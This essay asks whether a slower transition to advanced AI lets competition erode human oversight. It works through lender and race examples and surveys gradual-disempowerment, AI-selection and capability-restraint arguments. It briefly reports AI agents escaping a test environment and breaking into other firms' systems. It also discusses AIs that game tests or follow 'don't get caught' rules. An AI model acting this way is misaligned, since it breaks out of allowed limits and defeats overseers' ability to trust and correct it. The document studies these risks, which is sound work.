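# Does a longer transition to advanced AI give competition more time to remove human oversight?

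## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence exists where people hold real power to make, check or veto decisions that an AI system could make alone. Banks, hospitals, armies and tax offices all make decisions of this kind, and AI systems can make a growing number of them faster and more cheaply than staff can. An organisation that keeps people involved in these decisions may therefore be at a disadvantage to its rivals. That disadvantage may hardly matter over a year or two, but over several decades it could compound until few such organisations are left. The same decades could also give governments time to write rules that cancel the rivals' advantage. Researchers and commentators have written much about this competitive pressure and, since 2026, about how fast AI should advance, but few have asked directly how one affects the other.

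### Two lenders

In a hypothetical example, two lenders in the same region each have $1 billion in outstanding small-business loans, mostly for $20,000 over three years. Both use the same AI system to assess applications. At the first lender, a loan officer reviews every file, calls the applicant if something looks odd, and makes the decision, using the AI's assessment only as advice. At the second, the AI approves or refuses applications on its own.

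The officer spends about ten hours on a loan, at a cost of $600. That is 3% of the sum lent, or one percentage point for each year of the loan. The second lender saves this point. It passes half to borrowers as a lower interest rate, which brings in customers, and keeps the other half as profit. This profit lets it lend much more, because lenders must hold capital against their loans, say ten cents for each dollar lent. Suppose the first lender adds $3 million of profit a year to its $100 million of capital, so it can lend 3% more each year. The second adds the same $3 million plus the $5 million it keeps from the saving, so it can lend 8% more. If nothing else changes, the two loan books grow as follows.

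| Years elapsed | Loans where officers decide | Loans where the AI decides | Officers' share of all lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion | 50% |
| 2 | $1.06 billion | $1.17 billion | 48% |
| 5 | $1.16 billion | $1.47 billion | 44% |
| 10 | $1.34 billion | $2.16 billion | 38% |
| 20 | $1.81 billion | $4.66 billion | 28% |
| 30 | $2.43 billion | $10.06 billion | 19% |

The first lender never has a bad year and more than doubles its lending. Its directors could go three decades without a crisis that forced them to think about loan officers. Meanwhile, the share of lending that a person decides falls from a half to a fifth.

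The first lender is an overseen organisation, meaning a firm or state that keeps human oversight where its rivals could drop it. The shift in the last column is selection, a change in the mix of organisations that happens because some grow, shrink, fail or are absorbed faster than others. Selection strength, written *s*, is the yearly growth rate of organisations without human oversight minus that of organisations with it. Here it is 8% minus 3%, or five percentage points. A round of competition is one cycle in which results are compared and resources move. For lenders, a round is the financial year, which ends with profit becoming capital. It might be a product generation for a carmaker or a war for a state.

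The table depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the officers add nothing worth $600. If they catch frauds that the AI misses, and the average saving is larger than their cost, then *s* is negative and the overseen lender gains instead. The second is that the gap stays the same for thirty years, although AI systems, wages and banking rules will all change in that time.

The transition starts when AI can first make important decisions about as well as people, and ends when it can make nearly all of them. In lending, it starts when AI's decisions are about as good as a loan officer's. The definition depends on what AI can do, which may differ greatly from what organisations let it do.

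### How oversight can disappear

Competition can remove oversight through imitation as well as through slow loss of market share. In imitation, an organisation changes its own practice to match successful rivals, without being replaced. The directors of the overseen lender can read their rival's accounts, and in year five, when officers decide 44% of the region's lending, they may dismiss the officers and let the AI decide. The share of loans decided by a person would then drop from 44% to zero in a single round, without any lender going bankrupt. Directors who expect to fall behind could do the same in year one, before any actual losses.

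Imitation is also reversible. If the automated lender's AI approved a thousand bad loans in one quarter, its directors might hire loan officers. A firm that has failed cannot restore oversight, so it matters a good deal whether oversight disappears because overseen organisations fail or because they drop it to survive.

A different process changes the AI systems themselves. Both lenders periodically replace their AI model and keep whichever version gives the best results. After several replacements, the models still in use will be those that made money, or that officers found persuasive, or that referred few awkward cases to a person. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects incentives to have a stronger effect among AIs than among people, because users will replace AIs that underperform. Even if the overseen lender's directors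 are entirely loyal to their officers, the AI that those officers oversee will still change, at a pace that depends on how often new models come out.

We can learn little about one of these processes from evidence about another. For example, bankruptcy figures can help us estimate how fast overseen firms go out of business, but they are almost no help in estimating how fast boards copy each other.

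### Real oversight and the signature

The directors can keep the officers more cheaply than they can dismiss them, by allowing two minutes for each file. At the same hourly wage, the cost of human review falls from $600 to $2 per file, and the growth gap almost closes. An officer still signs every loan, but the firm has lost the control that human review provided.

Competition therefore creates strong pressure to remove real oversight but almost none to remove a nominal sign-off. An inspector who counted signatures could report complete human oversight in a region where AI decided every loan. Mowshowitz doubts that formal review is worth much when reviewers do not understand the decision and know they will probably lose their jobs if they argue or slow things down. He also expects some people to serve as fronts for AI systems when a document requires a human name.

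Even specialists find it hard to draw the line. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a short paper on AI systems that do AI research, holds that no system should improve itself without explicit human approval, but acknowledges that the criteria for "meaningful human approval" remain unclear. How often the officer overrules the AI is not enough to tell, because a rate near zero could mean either that the officer is a rubber stamp or that the AI is excellent. A better test is whether the officer has the time, information and skill to reach a different answer, and can refuse a loan without being punished. Each of these costs money. Skill may be the hardest to maintain, because an officer who has agreed with the AI for ten years has had little practice judging borrowers without it.

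### Why institutions serve people

The loss of loan officers would be a minor matter if it stopped at lending, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that it could be part of something much larger. The title refers to humanity losing influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. The closest example may be a state that lives on oil revenue, which needs little from its citizens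 and so can listen to them less.

AI that does the work more cheaply would weaken institutions' dependence on people, and competition gives firms and states a reason to adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues add that one institution cannot be relied on to correct another. A government might tax AI profits to support citizens who no longer earn wages, but those citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from replacing people would also have money to spend on changing the law and public opinion. People could lose control without a coup if elections continue and politicians still sign the bills, but AI systems advise on which laws to pass, draft them, and explain what the existing law says.

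The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, is unconvinced. He asks when humans were ever in control, and he expects AIs to check one another rather than combine against people. Mowshowitz correctly replies that the thesis doesn't require AIs to combine. In the lender example, nobody conspires, and the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Cowen's question about control is harder to dismiss, because the thesis rests on the historical claim that institutions were responsive largely because they needed people, and historians could dispute how far that holds.

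"Gradual" here means as opposed to a sudden takeover, and doesn't imply any particular number of years. Mowshowitz reports one reader's estimate that the process might take five to ten years. So the thesis is that a slow transition doesn't guarantee safety, which is a weaker claim than that a slower transition is more dangerous.

### Why duration became a practical question

Proposals to slow AI down go back at least to 2023, but in 2026 they came from inside the leading companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies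 published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one, as Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

In the full text, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers write that society may need to gain time to "strengthen oversight", among other things. They also say that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, which makes competition the obstacle to gaining time. They do not discuss how, during the years gained, the same pressure would affect the lenders and ministries that use AI.

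In September the calls became more specific. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a common pace, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. He wants outside evaluators in each company first, then coordination among companies in democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to make their systems reliable. The extra time would also let the public deliberate.

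The concrete steps so far are much shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. His company, Anthropic, adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project's own plan, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Advocates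 of an outright international ban contemplate a delay of decades.

These are different proposals, and an argument for one may not apply to another. In the lending case, the officers lost two points of market share over two years and thirty-one over thirty years. A firm can keep up an expensive practice for two years out of habit or by drawing on savings. But two years gives a legislature little time to pass a law on human decisions, see how firms evade it, and amend it. Amodei's extra year or two could be worth having even if a forty-year transition would ruin oversight.

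Each added year brings another round of this competition only if it comes after AI can match a loan officer. Slower AI development also doesn't guarantee that people will be replaced more slowly. Under the 2040 plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, well before superintelligence arrives, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### The answers on offer

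One answer is that a longer transition lets competition remove more oversight. The cheaper lender gains customers and capital in every additional year that AI can do the job, and these small gains compound.

Others would expect a longer transition to protect oversight. Legislators could use the extra years to pass a mandate (a law requiring that a human be present or make the decision) and close its loopholes. Borrowers could find out which lender treats them better, and engineers could bring down the cost of a proper review.

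It is also possible that the length of the transition makes little difference. The cost gap may be too small to matter over any realistic period. Boards may copy their rivals so quickly that oversight is gone within five years, whether the transition lasts ten years or forty. Or the outcome may depend mainly on what happens after the transition, when AI can make nearly every decision and the lender that still employs loan officers has to keep paying them.

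## The case that a longer transition removes more human oversight

The claim that extra years would cost human oversight rests on five premises.

1. Human oversight is costly. An organisation that keeps it pays more, or decides more slowly, than one that hands the same decisions to AI.
2. Organisations differ in how much oversight they keep.
3. Money, customers or territory flow to the organisations that keep less.
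4. The contest repeats, and each round starts from the results of the one before.
5. A longer transition contains more rounds.

If all five premises are true and nothing else changes, people will make fewer decisions at the end of a forty-year transition than at the end of a ten-year one. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have defended the first four, mostly in work on other questions. No one seems to have defended the fifth for AI specifically, although two authors have argued something similar about technology in general.

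### Minds that do their own thinking

An early version of the argument is about minds instead of firms. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people who have copied their brains into software and can buy mental skills from specialists. They might rent arithmetic when they do their accounts, hire a language module to put their thoughts into words, and eventually pay an "executive" module to manage their personal lives. Some prefer to do their own thinking, and Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. Although everyone chooses freely, he expects more efficient minds to outcompete those that keep their own judgment until the latter disappear.

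Bostrom described this outcome to weaken readers' confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, not to predict it. He also described how it might not happen. Mental skills may work well only when fitted to each other, and then a complete, human-like mind could be as efficient as a collection of separately hired skills. A loan officer's skills might be like this. If she judges borrowers well because she also handles their complaints and knows the local employers, a bank that automates only her decisions could lose more than it saves. Bostrom saw no strong reason to count on mental skills depending on each other in this way.

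### Firms and states that keep people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to companies and governments. They expect AI to become better and faster than managers at choosing investments, running supply chains and predicting markets. A company that kept strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage to one that gave AI substantial control, and might be unable to compete. Investors would widen the gap, because they have reason to prefer a business that runs on AI and can expand by buying computing power to one that has to find and train people.

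Employers also pay taxes on human staff and follow safety and minimum-wage rules for them, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. A bank that plans to automate lending in ten years has little reason to train loan officers today, and a graduate has little reason to become one. By the tenth year, good loan officers are scarce, which gives the bank another reason to automate.

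Kulveit and colleagues draw no conclusion about duration from this, but it implies that a long, predictable transition would erode human expertise more than a short one, even if firms that keep human oversight never lose a customer. In a five-year transition, most of the loan officers who learned to judge borrowers without AI would still be working. After forty years, nearly all of them would have retired. If young people had seen the change coming and chosen other careers, a bank that wanted human judgment back would have almost nobody to hire.

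The same authors expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give AI more power. They think the first countries to adopt AI would gain a particular advantage in military technology, economic planning and diplomacy. They also give a reason for automating government that has little to do with foreign rivals. AI administrators, if a government can control them, don't take bribes, build their own power bases or defy orders out of personal conviction. A ruler with no rivals abroad might still want to replace human officials with AI, so ending competition would not protect every human role.

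Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They are more cautious in their detailed discussion, where companies with strict oversight "would likely" be at a disadvantage and states that rely on people "might" be. They don't estimate how fast displacement would happen in either place. If automated firms grow only a tenth of a percentage point faster each year, "eventually" could mean many centuries, far longer than any transition that people are now debating. They also give no figures for how much organisations differ in the oversight they keep, though they suggest collecting some by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

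Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to a claim about time. (The title refers to the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They argue that a firm may want to keep some discretion over its decisions but have to give it up because it competes with firms that have no such scruples. If a whole economy kept people involved in its decisions, it would grow far more slowly than its technology allowed, since people decide orders of magnitude more slowly than machines. Anyone sufficiently motivated could still take the unused opportunity. They conclude that this arrangement would be "unsustainable over a longer time frame".

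Unlike the slow divergence of the two lenders, this requires only that someone removes human oversight at some point. Suppose every bank in a country keeps its loan officers, and each year there is a 3% chance that one bank will dismiss its own. The chance that this happens within ten years is 26%, and within forty years it is 70%. Until a bank does this, no bank has gained anything from automation, and a regulator would see no trend.

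However, Growiec and Prettner are discussing what happens once AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, which is roughly when the transition ends. If they are right, human oversight would not survive long after that point, but it doesn't follow that a slower transition would remove more oversight before then. While people are still better at some decisions, a firm gains nothing by excluding them from those decisions.

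### Two teams and the moment of handover

In a simple hypothetical model, rivalry can remove oversight even when both sides want to keep it. Two teams race to finish a project that takes 1,000 units of work, and whoever finishes first gets the whole market. A team with people in charge completes 100 units a year. A team that hands control to AI would complete 80 in year one, but AI improves, so this figure rises by 5 each year, reaching 100 in year five and 125 in year ten. Both teams would like to keep people in charge until the start of year nine to allow time to test the AI.

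| Team hands control to AI at the start of | Years needed to finish |
|---|---|
| Year 4 | 9.44 |
| Year 6 | 9.40 |
| Year 7 | 9.44 |
| Year 8 | 9.52 |
| Year 9 | 9.64 |

If both teams wait until year nine to give the AI control, they tie. One team can win by about six weeks if it hands over control in year eight instead. Its rival can then beat it by handing over in year seven, and the first team can respond by moving to year six. Neither team gains by going earlier than that, because before year six the AI is no better than the people it would replace, and a team that handed over in year four would fall behind. Both teams end up giving the AI control three years earlier than they wanted, and neither is more likely to win than if both had waited.

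The result assumes that finishing a few weeks earlier wins an entire market, and that the tests have no effect on the work. If a team that skipped the tests made one mistake that set it back 30 units, which is less than four months of human work, it would lose everything it gained by handing over in year six instead of year nine. In many industries the second firm to finish also makes money, so firms there could be more patient.

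The model supports the premise that rewards go to whoever keeps less oversight, but not the claim that a longer transition removes more of it. If the AI improves half as fast, it matches people in year nine instead of year five, and the teams keep control for about four years longer. Those extra years all come before the transition, which starts when AI first rivals people. Once it starts, both teams hand over control almost at once, whether the transition lasts another five years or another fifty.

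### Farming, and the time that selection needs

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a better reason to think that time itself matters. It calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Its main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had larger populations. As they grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land, and their numbers usually let them win. The foragers had to move away, take up farming, or die. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming.

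Few foragers would have chosen that result, since early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody was in a position to make the choice. A band could refuse to farm, but it could not stop its neighbours from farming and multiplying. Assadi offers this account as a plausible reading of the evidence. The account combines selection with imitation, since some foragers became farmers and survived.

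Modern countries, by contrast, keep many practices that seem to weaken them in competition. One of Assadi's examples is the strict limits many of them place on nuclear power, which he considers safer than fossil fuels. He thinks such practices are possible partly because people now live far above subsistence, and partly because technology changes quickly. In genetics, a "selective sweep" is the spread of an advantageous variant through a population until almost every member has it. Sweeps take time, so if technology changes quickly, a practice that suits one level of technology may lose its advantage before it has spread far. Assadi cites the complaint that generals always fight the last war, which is a criticism only because wars change. He argues that if technological change slowed or stopped, selection might have time to act on institutions again.

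Bostrom had used similar reasoning about human biology. Most people in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, so they do not maximise their number of descendants. He attributed this to desires that evolved in other conditions and have not adapted to birth control and welfare programmes. If technology and social organisation were "magically frozen", he expected people to evolve a stronger wish for children, or an aversion to contraception. Cultural change might raise birth rates sooner than genetic change. He pointed to the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

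Both authors' reasoning bears on proposals to slow AI down, although neither was writing about how long a transition to advanced AI should take. Suppose hospitals receive a new generation of diagnostic AI every year, and each generation works best with a different arrangement. One year the most successful hospitals have doctors review every scan, and the next year the most successful have doctors review only the doubtful ones. No arrangement would have time to become universal. If a single generation stayed in use for fifteen years, hospitals could work out which arrangement was cheapest, and those that used it could expand and displace the others.

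This protection works only while new technology keeps changing which practice wins. If hospitals with fewer doctors have lower costs whichever model they use, a new model doesn't interrupt the spread of that practice, and a better one may speed it up. Rapid progress would have protected foragers if every new tool had favoured a different way of life, but not if each had been a better plough. Human oversight may be closer to the plough case once AI matches people, since every further improvement leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch. Assadi's argument is stronger for the years when AI's reliability is still uneven, and a review that is worthwhile with one model is wasted on the next.

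He is also less pessimistic about AI than the farming example suggests. He thinks AI systems that can do nearly all human work might preserve a society's values indefinitely, because they don't have to age or die, and their owners could reset them if their goals drifted. He also names three conditions, including a world government, that could each stop competition from deciding the outcome.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether societies choose their technology or have to adapt to it. According to military-economic adaptationism, a theory of technological change, both sides can be right, but at different scales. A single ministry's decision to buy a new system depends on its budget, its unions and the personalities involved. Across many states and several centuries, few of these local differences last, because states whose choices make them poorer or weaker lose wars, lose trade or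 copy their rivals. One country could therefore keep people in charge of its tax office for decades without disproving the theory, which makes the theory hard to test against a single transition. Forty years is short compared with the thousands of years that the transition to farming took, although a modern bank compares its results with its rivals' far more often than foragers fought farmers.

### Selection among AI systems

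Competition also affects which AI systems organisations use. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, because companies and armies adapt them to different purposes. New systems resemble older ones, because developers build on what they have. Some systems spread more than others, because users copy the ones that perform well. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes make more money, which gives its owner's rivals a reason to use similar systems.

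In one scenario, human oversight disappears gradually. Staff check the AI's work carefully at first. When they have found nothing to correct for months or years, the company ends the checks to save money. Later it gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to give AI this much control lose influence to those that do.

Staff stop checking because they have seen a long run without errors, and a longer transition leaves time for more such runs, though Hendrycks does not spell this out. If an AI fails disastrously once in twenty years on average, it has about a 60% chance of getting through its first ten years without a disaster. Its overseers would still be needed after that decade, but a manager who had to justify their salaries would find it difficult to explain why.

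In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but do not think that selfish AI follows. In their view, a process can be more or less Darwinian. Wild animals inherit their traits from a few parents and change mostly by small, unplanned steps, whereas AI developers plan changes, borrow from competitors, and sometimes replace a design completely. They think this is more like the breeding of domestic animals, in which people decide which traits to keep. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. He expects developers to select AI for helpfulness in much the same way, even in a fierce commercial race. Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar view for a different reason in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that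 animals have drives because they must keep themselves alive, while language models produce text for people and take their goals from users' requests.

A group of biologists and AI researchers objected to Boudry that breeders can only select for what they can see, and that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without any knowledge of genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI, unlike a dog, might know what it is being tested for. Hendrycks points out that an AI that merely appears useful can spread as well as one that is useful. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that AIs that reproduced without human supervision would be very dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing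 self-replicating agents.

Even if the domestication argument is entirely right and every AI on the market obeys its owner, the lender that employs loan officers still grows more slowly than its rival. Obedience also makes it easier to dismiss the officers, because the owner has less to fear from leaving the AI alone. Domestication does help, because an obedient AI would give control back if its owner asked. But an owner who expects to lose customers by taking control back has little reason to ask.

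Boudry and Friederich mention selection among organisations only in passing. They list empires and human societies among the marginal cases of natural selection, because societies can grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. These cases are marginal in how closely they resemble biological evolution, but their effects can still be large. The overseen lender's market share can fall from a half to a fifth without any lender reproducing. Such selection may not produce anything new, as evolution produced the eye, but here it only has to favour one of two existing practices.

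The speed of this sorting depends on how much organisations differ. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher that a population adapts at a rate proportional to the variation within it. With the two lenders' growth gap of five percentage points, the share of loans decided by officers would fall by a little over one percentage point in the next year if it started at half, but by only about a twentieth of a point if it started at 99%. So where almost every organisation still keeps human oversight, competition can take a long time to produce any visible change, and a short transition might end before it does.

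### Counting rounds instead of years

Hendrycks writes that what matters for evolution among AIs is "not absolute time, but the number of generations". A human generation takes decades, but he thinks many AI generations could eventually fit into a few minutes. If so, even a very short transition would contain more than enough generations for evolution to act, and a longer one would hardly add to the danger.

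His remark also complicates the premise that a longer transition contains more rounds of competition. Suppose it takes twenty generations of AI models to get from the first system that rivals a loan officer to one that can make nearly every decision in the economy. If developers release a generation every six months, the transition lasts ten years. If governments persuade them to release one every two years, it lasts forty. Either way, lenders choose between new models twenty times, so the models go through no more selection in the slow transition than in the fast one. But in the slow transition lenders close their annual accounts forty times instead of ten, and each time the automated lender has more profit to turn into new loans.

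Slowing AI development adds rounds of competition only where their timing doesn't depend on new AI models. Banks report profits and governments pass budgets every year, however fast AI develops. Wars follow no timetable, but a longer transition leaves more time for one to break out. If organisations that keep human oversight fall behind mainly through yearly differences in profit, a longer transition gives those differences more time to build up. But if they drop oversight mainly when a much better model comes out, a longer transition delays the loss of oversight without increasing it.

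## The cases that a longer transition protects oversight, or changes little

The argument that a longer transition protects human oversight starts from the fact that government, like lenders' accounts, follows the calendar however fast AI develops. Parliaments sit for a limited number of weeks a year, courts can take years to settle what a law means, and voters choose a government every four or five years. If developers release a new model every two years instead of every six months, all three have four times as long to respond to each one.

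### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine that everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

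Rapid change is difficult because not everything speeds up equally. People still need time to read, argue and learn from mistakes, and many institutions have fixed timetables. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare fitting a century of progress into a decade to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

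They argue only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, and they say they are not arguing that such progress would be worse than the usual kind. So the claim that slower progress protects human oversight is an inference from their work.

It is reasonable to infer that a longer transition would protect oversight in lending. Suppose a legislature takes three years to pass a law requiring a loan officer to decide every application. Lenders comply by giving officers two minutes per application. Inspectors take two years to discover this, and the legislature takes another three to close the loophole. If the transition lasts five years, AI can make nearly every lending decision by the time the inspectors report, whereas a forty-year transition gives the legislature time to fix the law several times.

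In a slower transition, a mistake also does less damage before anyone notices it. If automated lending rises steadily from nothing to 80% of the market, it gains 16 percentage points a year over five years, or two points a year over forty. Suppose a regulator discovers at the end of year two that the AI is approving fraudulent loans. The AI would be handling 32% of lending in the fast case and 4% in the slow one. In the slow case, plenty of loan officers could still take over the work. But a shift of two points a year is easy to overlook, particularly if no lender fails because of it.

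A longer transition also gives the cheaper lender more financial years in which to grow. So the argument from slow institutions gives good reason to expect that law would keep up better with technology, but less reason to expect that it would keep up better with competition.

### Restraint and what it costs

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, made a fuller case for more time in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", meaning deliberate limits on how fast developers make AI more powerful. His main reason is that research on keeping AI under control takes time, even if AI does most of it, and people may lose control for good if developers build each generation before they know how to control it. He also mentions that restraint could give societies time to bring AI into their institutions in ways that preserve checks and balances.

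He would prefer repeated checks to a single long pause. Before each new stage of development, a company would have to convince a neutral body that the next system was safe, much as aircraft makers do. He is fairly optimistic that a national government could run such a scheme for companies within its borders. Making it work between rival states would be harder, but he thinks people exaggerate how strongly those states are compelled to race.

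In Carlsmith's example, two countries could each build superintelligence. Each faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, rushing too makes sense. But if both go slowly, the chance falls to 10%. A country that then broke away and rushed would add 40 percentage points to its own risk of extinction, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Carlsmith warns that the example no longer holds if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

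The two lenders are in a worse position than these countries. A lender gains customers if it dismisses its officers while its rival keeps them, and it risks nothing comparable to extinction. It therefore has a reason to dismiss them whatever the rival does. So governments might agree on how fast to develop AI but still fail to agree on keeping people in charge of ordinary decisions.

Delay has a downside even when everyone cooperates. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each added year would easily lower the risk that much for some years, though perhaps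 not for decades.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year of delay then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, the sixth by 0.66 and the fifteenth by 0.09. Someone who counted only the deaths of people now alive would end the delay after five years, while someone who counted only threats to humanity's survival would end it after fourteen.

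Carlsmith also doubts that restraint could hold for decades. Governments can track specialised chips and inspect data centres, but they can't easily tell whether researchers abroad are learning to get the same results from fewer chips. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. This progress might slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did the research. He guesses that limits on chips could work for at least a few years, which he considers the most valuable.

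He worries most about how restraint would affect power. The surveillance needed to stop secret research everywhere would be frightening in itself. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. No neutral body can do this between hostile states, so one country or coalition might control the most powerful AI and also decide who else may build it. Restraint might also make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states. He still supports serious efforts to make restraint possible.

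These worries apply to human oversight too. A coalition strong enough to stop everyone else from racing would need its own officials and soldiers less if it had AI to replace them. Carlsmith wants the extra years mostly as AI approaches the most dangerous levels. AI would probably have matched loan officers long before then, and lenders would go on competing throughout the delay unless a separate law stopped them.

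### Whether delay makes a handover more voluntary

A slower handover might also be more voluntary. If AI will eventually have effective control of most decisions anyway, extra years at least give people time to settle the terms.

The objection is that a government delays AI by force, stopping people from using it, including the lender that wants to automate and the borrower who wants the cheaper loan. Force may be justified if it prevents something worse, but then the case for delay rests on the harm it prevents, not on free choice. A delay of a few years might be wise, but a delay of centuries might be reckless because other dangers would build up in the meantime.

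The best reply is that people can each choose freely and still produce an outcome they would not have chosen together. Bostrom describes this problem when discussing minds that outsource their thinking. A million people might all want minds like their own to survive into the distant future, but each spends their money on something else because they know one person's spending will make almost no difference. Borrowers could be in the same position. Each saves $300 on a $20,000 loan by choosing the automated lender, so all of them might choose it even if they would all prefer to live in a region where people still judge loans.

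A vote to keep loan officers would coerce the borrowers who disagreed. But it would decide how the region as a whole handles lending, which no borrower can do alone. Whether that makes the handover more voluntary depends on whether the majority's will counts or each person's. A longer transition leaves time for more such votes but doesn't ensure that anyone holds one.

### How much selection explains

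Everyone so far has assumed that competition favours the cheaper practice. The political scientist Samuel Bagg, in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, gives reasons to be wary of such predictions, though he does not discuss AI. He does not deny that selection acts on human institutions. But he argues that even if every important social practice exists because it is good at spreading, knowing this does not usually help explain what people do.

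Selection often helps explain traits in biology. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and mate, so a biologist who discovers an odd trait knows where to look for its purpose. A social practice, however, can spread for almost any reason. Bagg suggests that people may move to the United States for the opportunities of capitalism, join the Islamic State because they reject capitalism, and leave conservative small towns for gay communities in big cities because they reject tradition. One could describe each group as growing by selection, but the supposed pressures contradict one another, and researchers cannot run experiments to find out which is strongest.

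Markets ought to be the easiest case for a theory of selection, since profit is a clear measure of success. Bagg imagines a machine that makes widgets from fewer materials, which spreads because owners can see that it saves money. Ordinary economics explains this without appealing to selection. Selection adds to the explanation when nobody knows why a firm is efficient. The firm may have happened on a good way of organising its staff, and it will grow even if its managers credit something else. But the theory doesn't identify which of the firm's many habits made the difference, and investors were already trying to find that out.

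If every director can see that loan officers cost more than they save, lenders will dismiss them soon after AI can do the job. This could happen within a few years, so it would make little difference whether the transition lasted ten years or forty. If nobody can tell whether officers pay for themselves, a lender that keeps them may grow faster or slower than one that doesn't, and it is hard to say in advance which. The officers' effect may also be small compared with differences in reputation, management or the cost of borrowing. Duration matters most where human oversight costs more than it saves but directors either can't see this or, out of loyalty or habit, don't act on it. A longer transition then gives lenders without the oversight more time to displace those that keep it.

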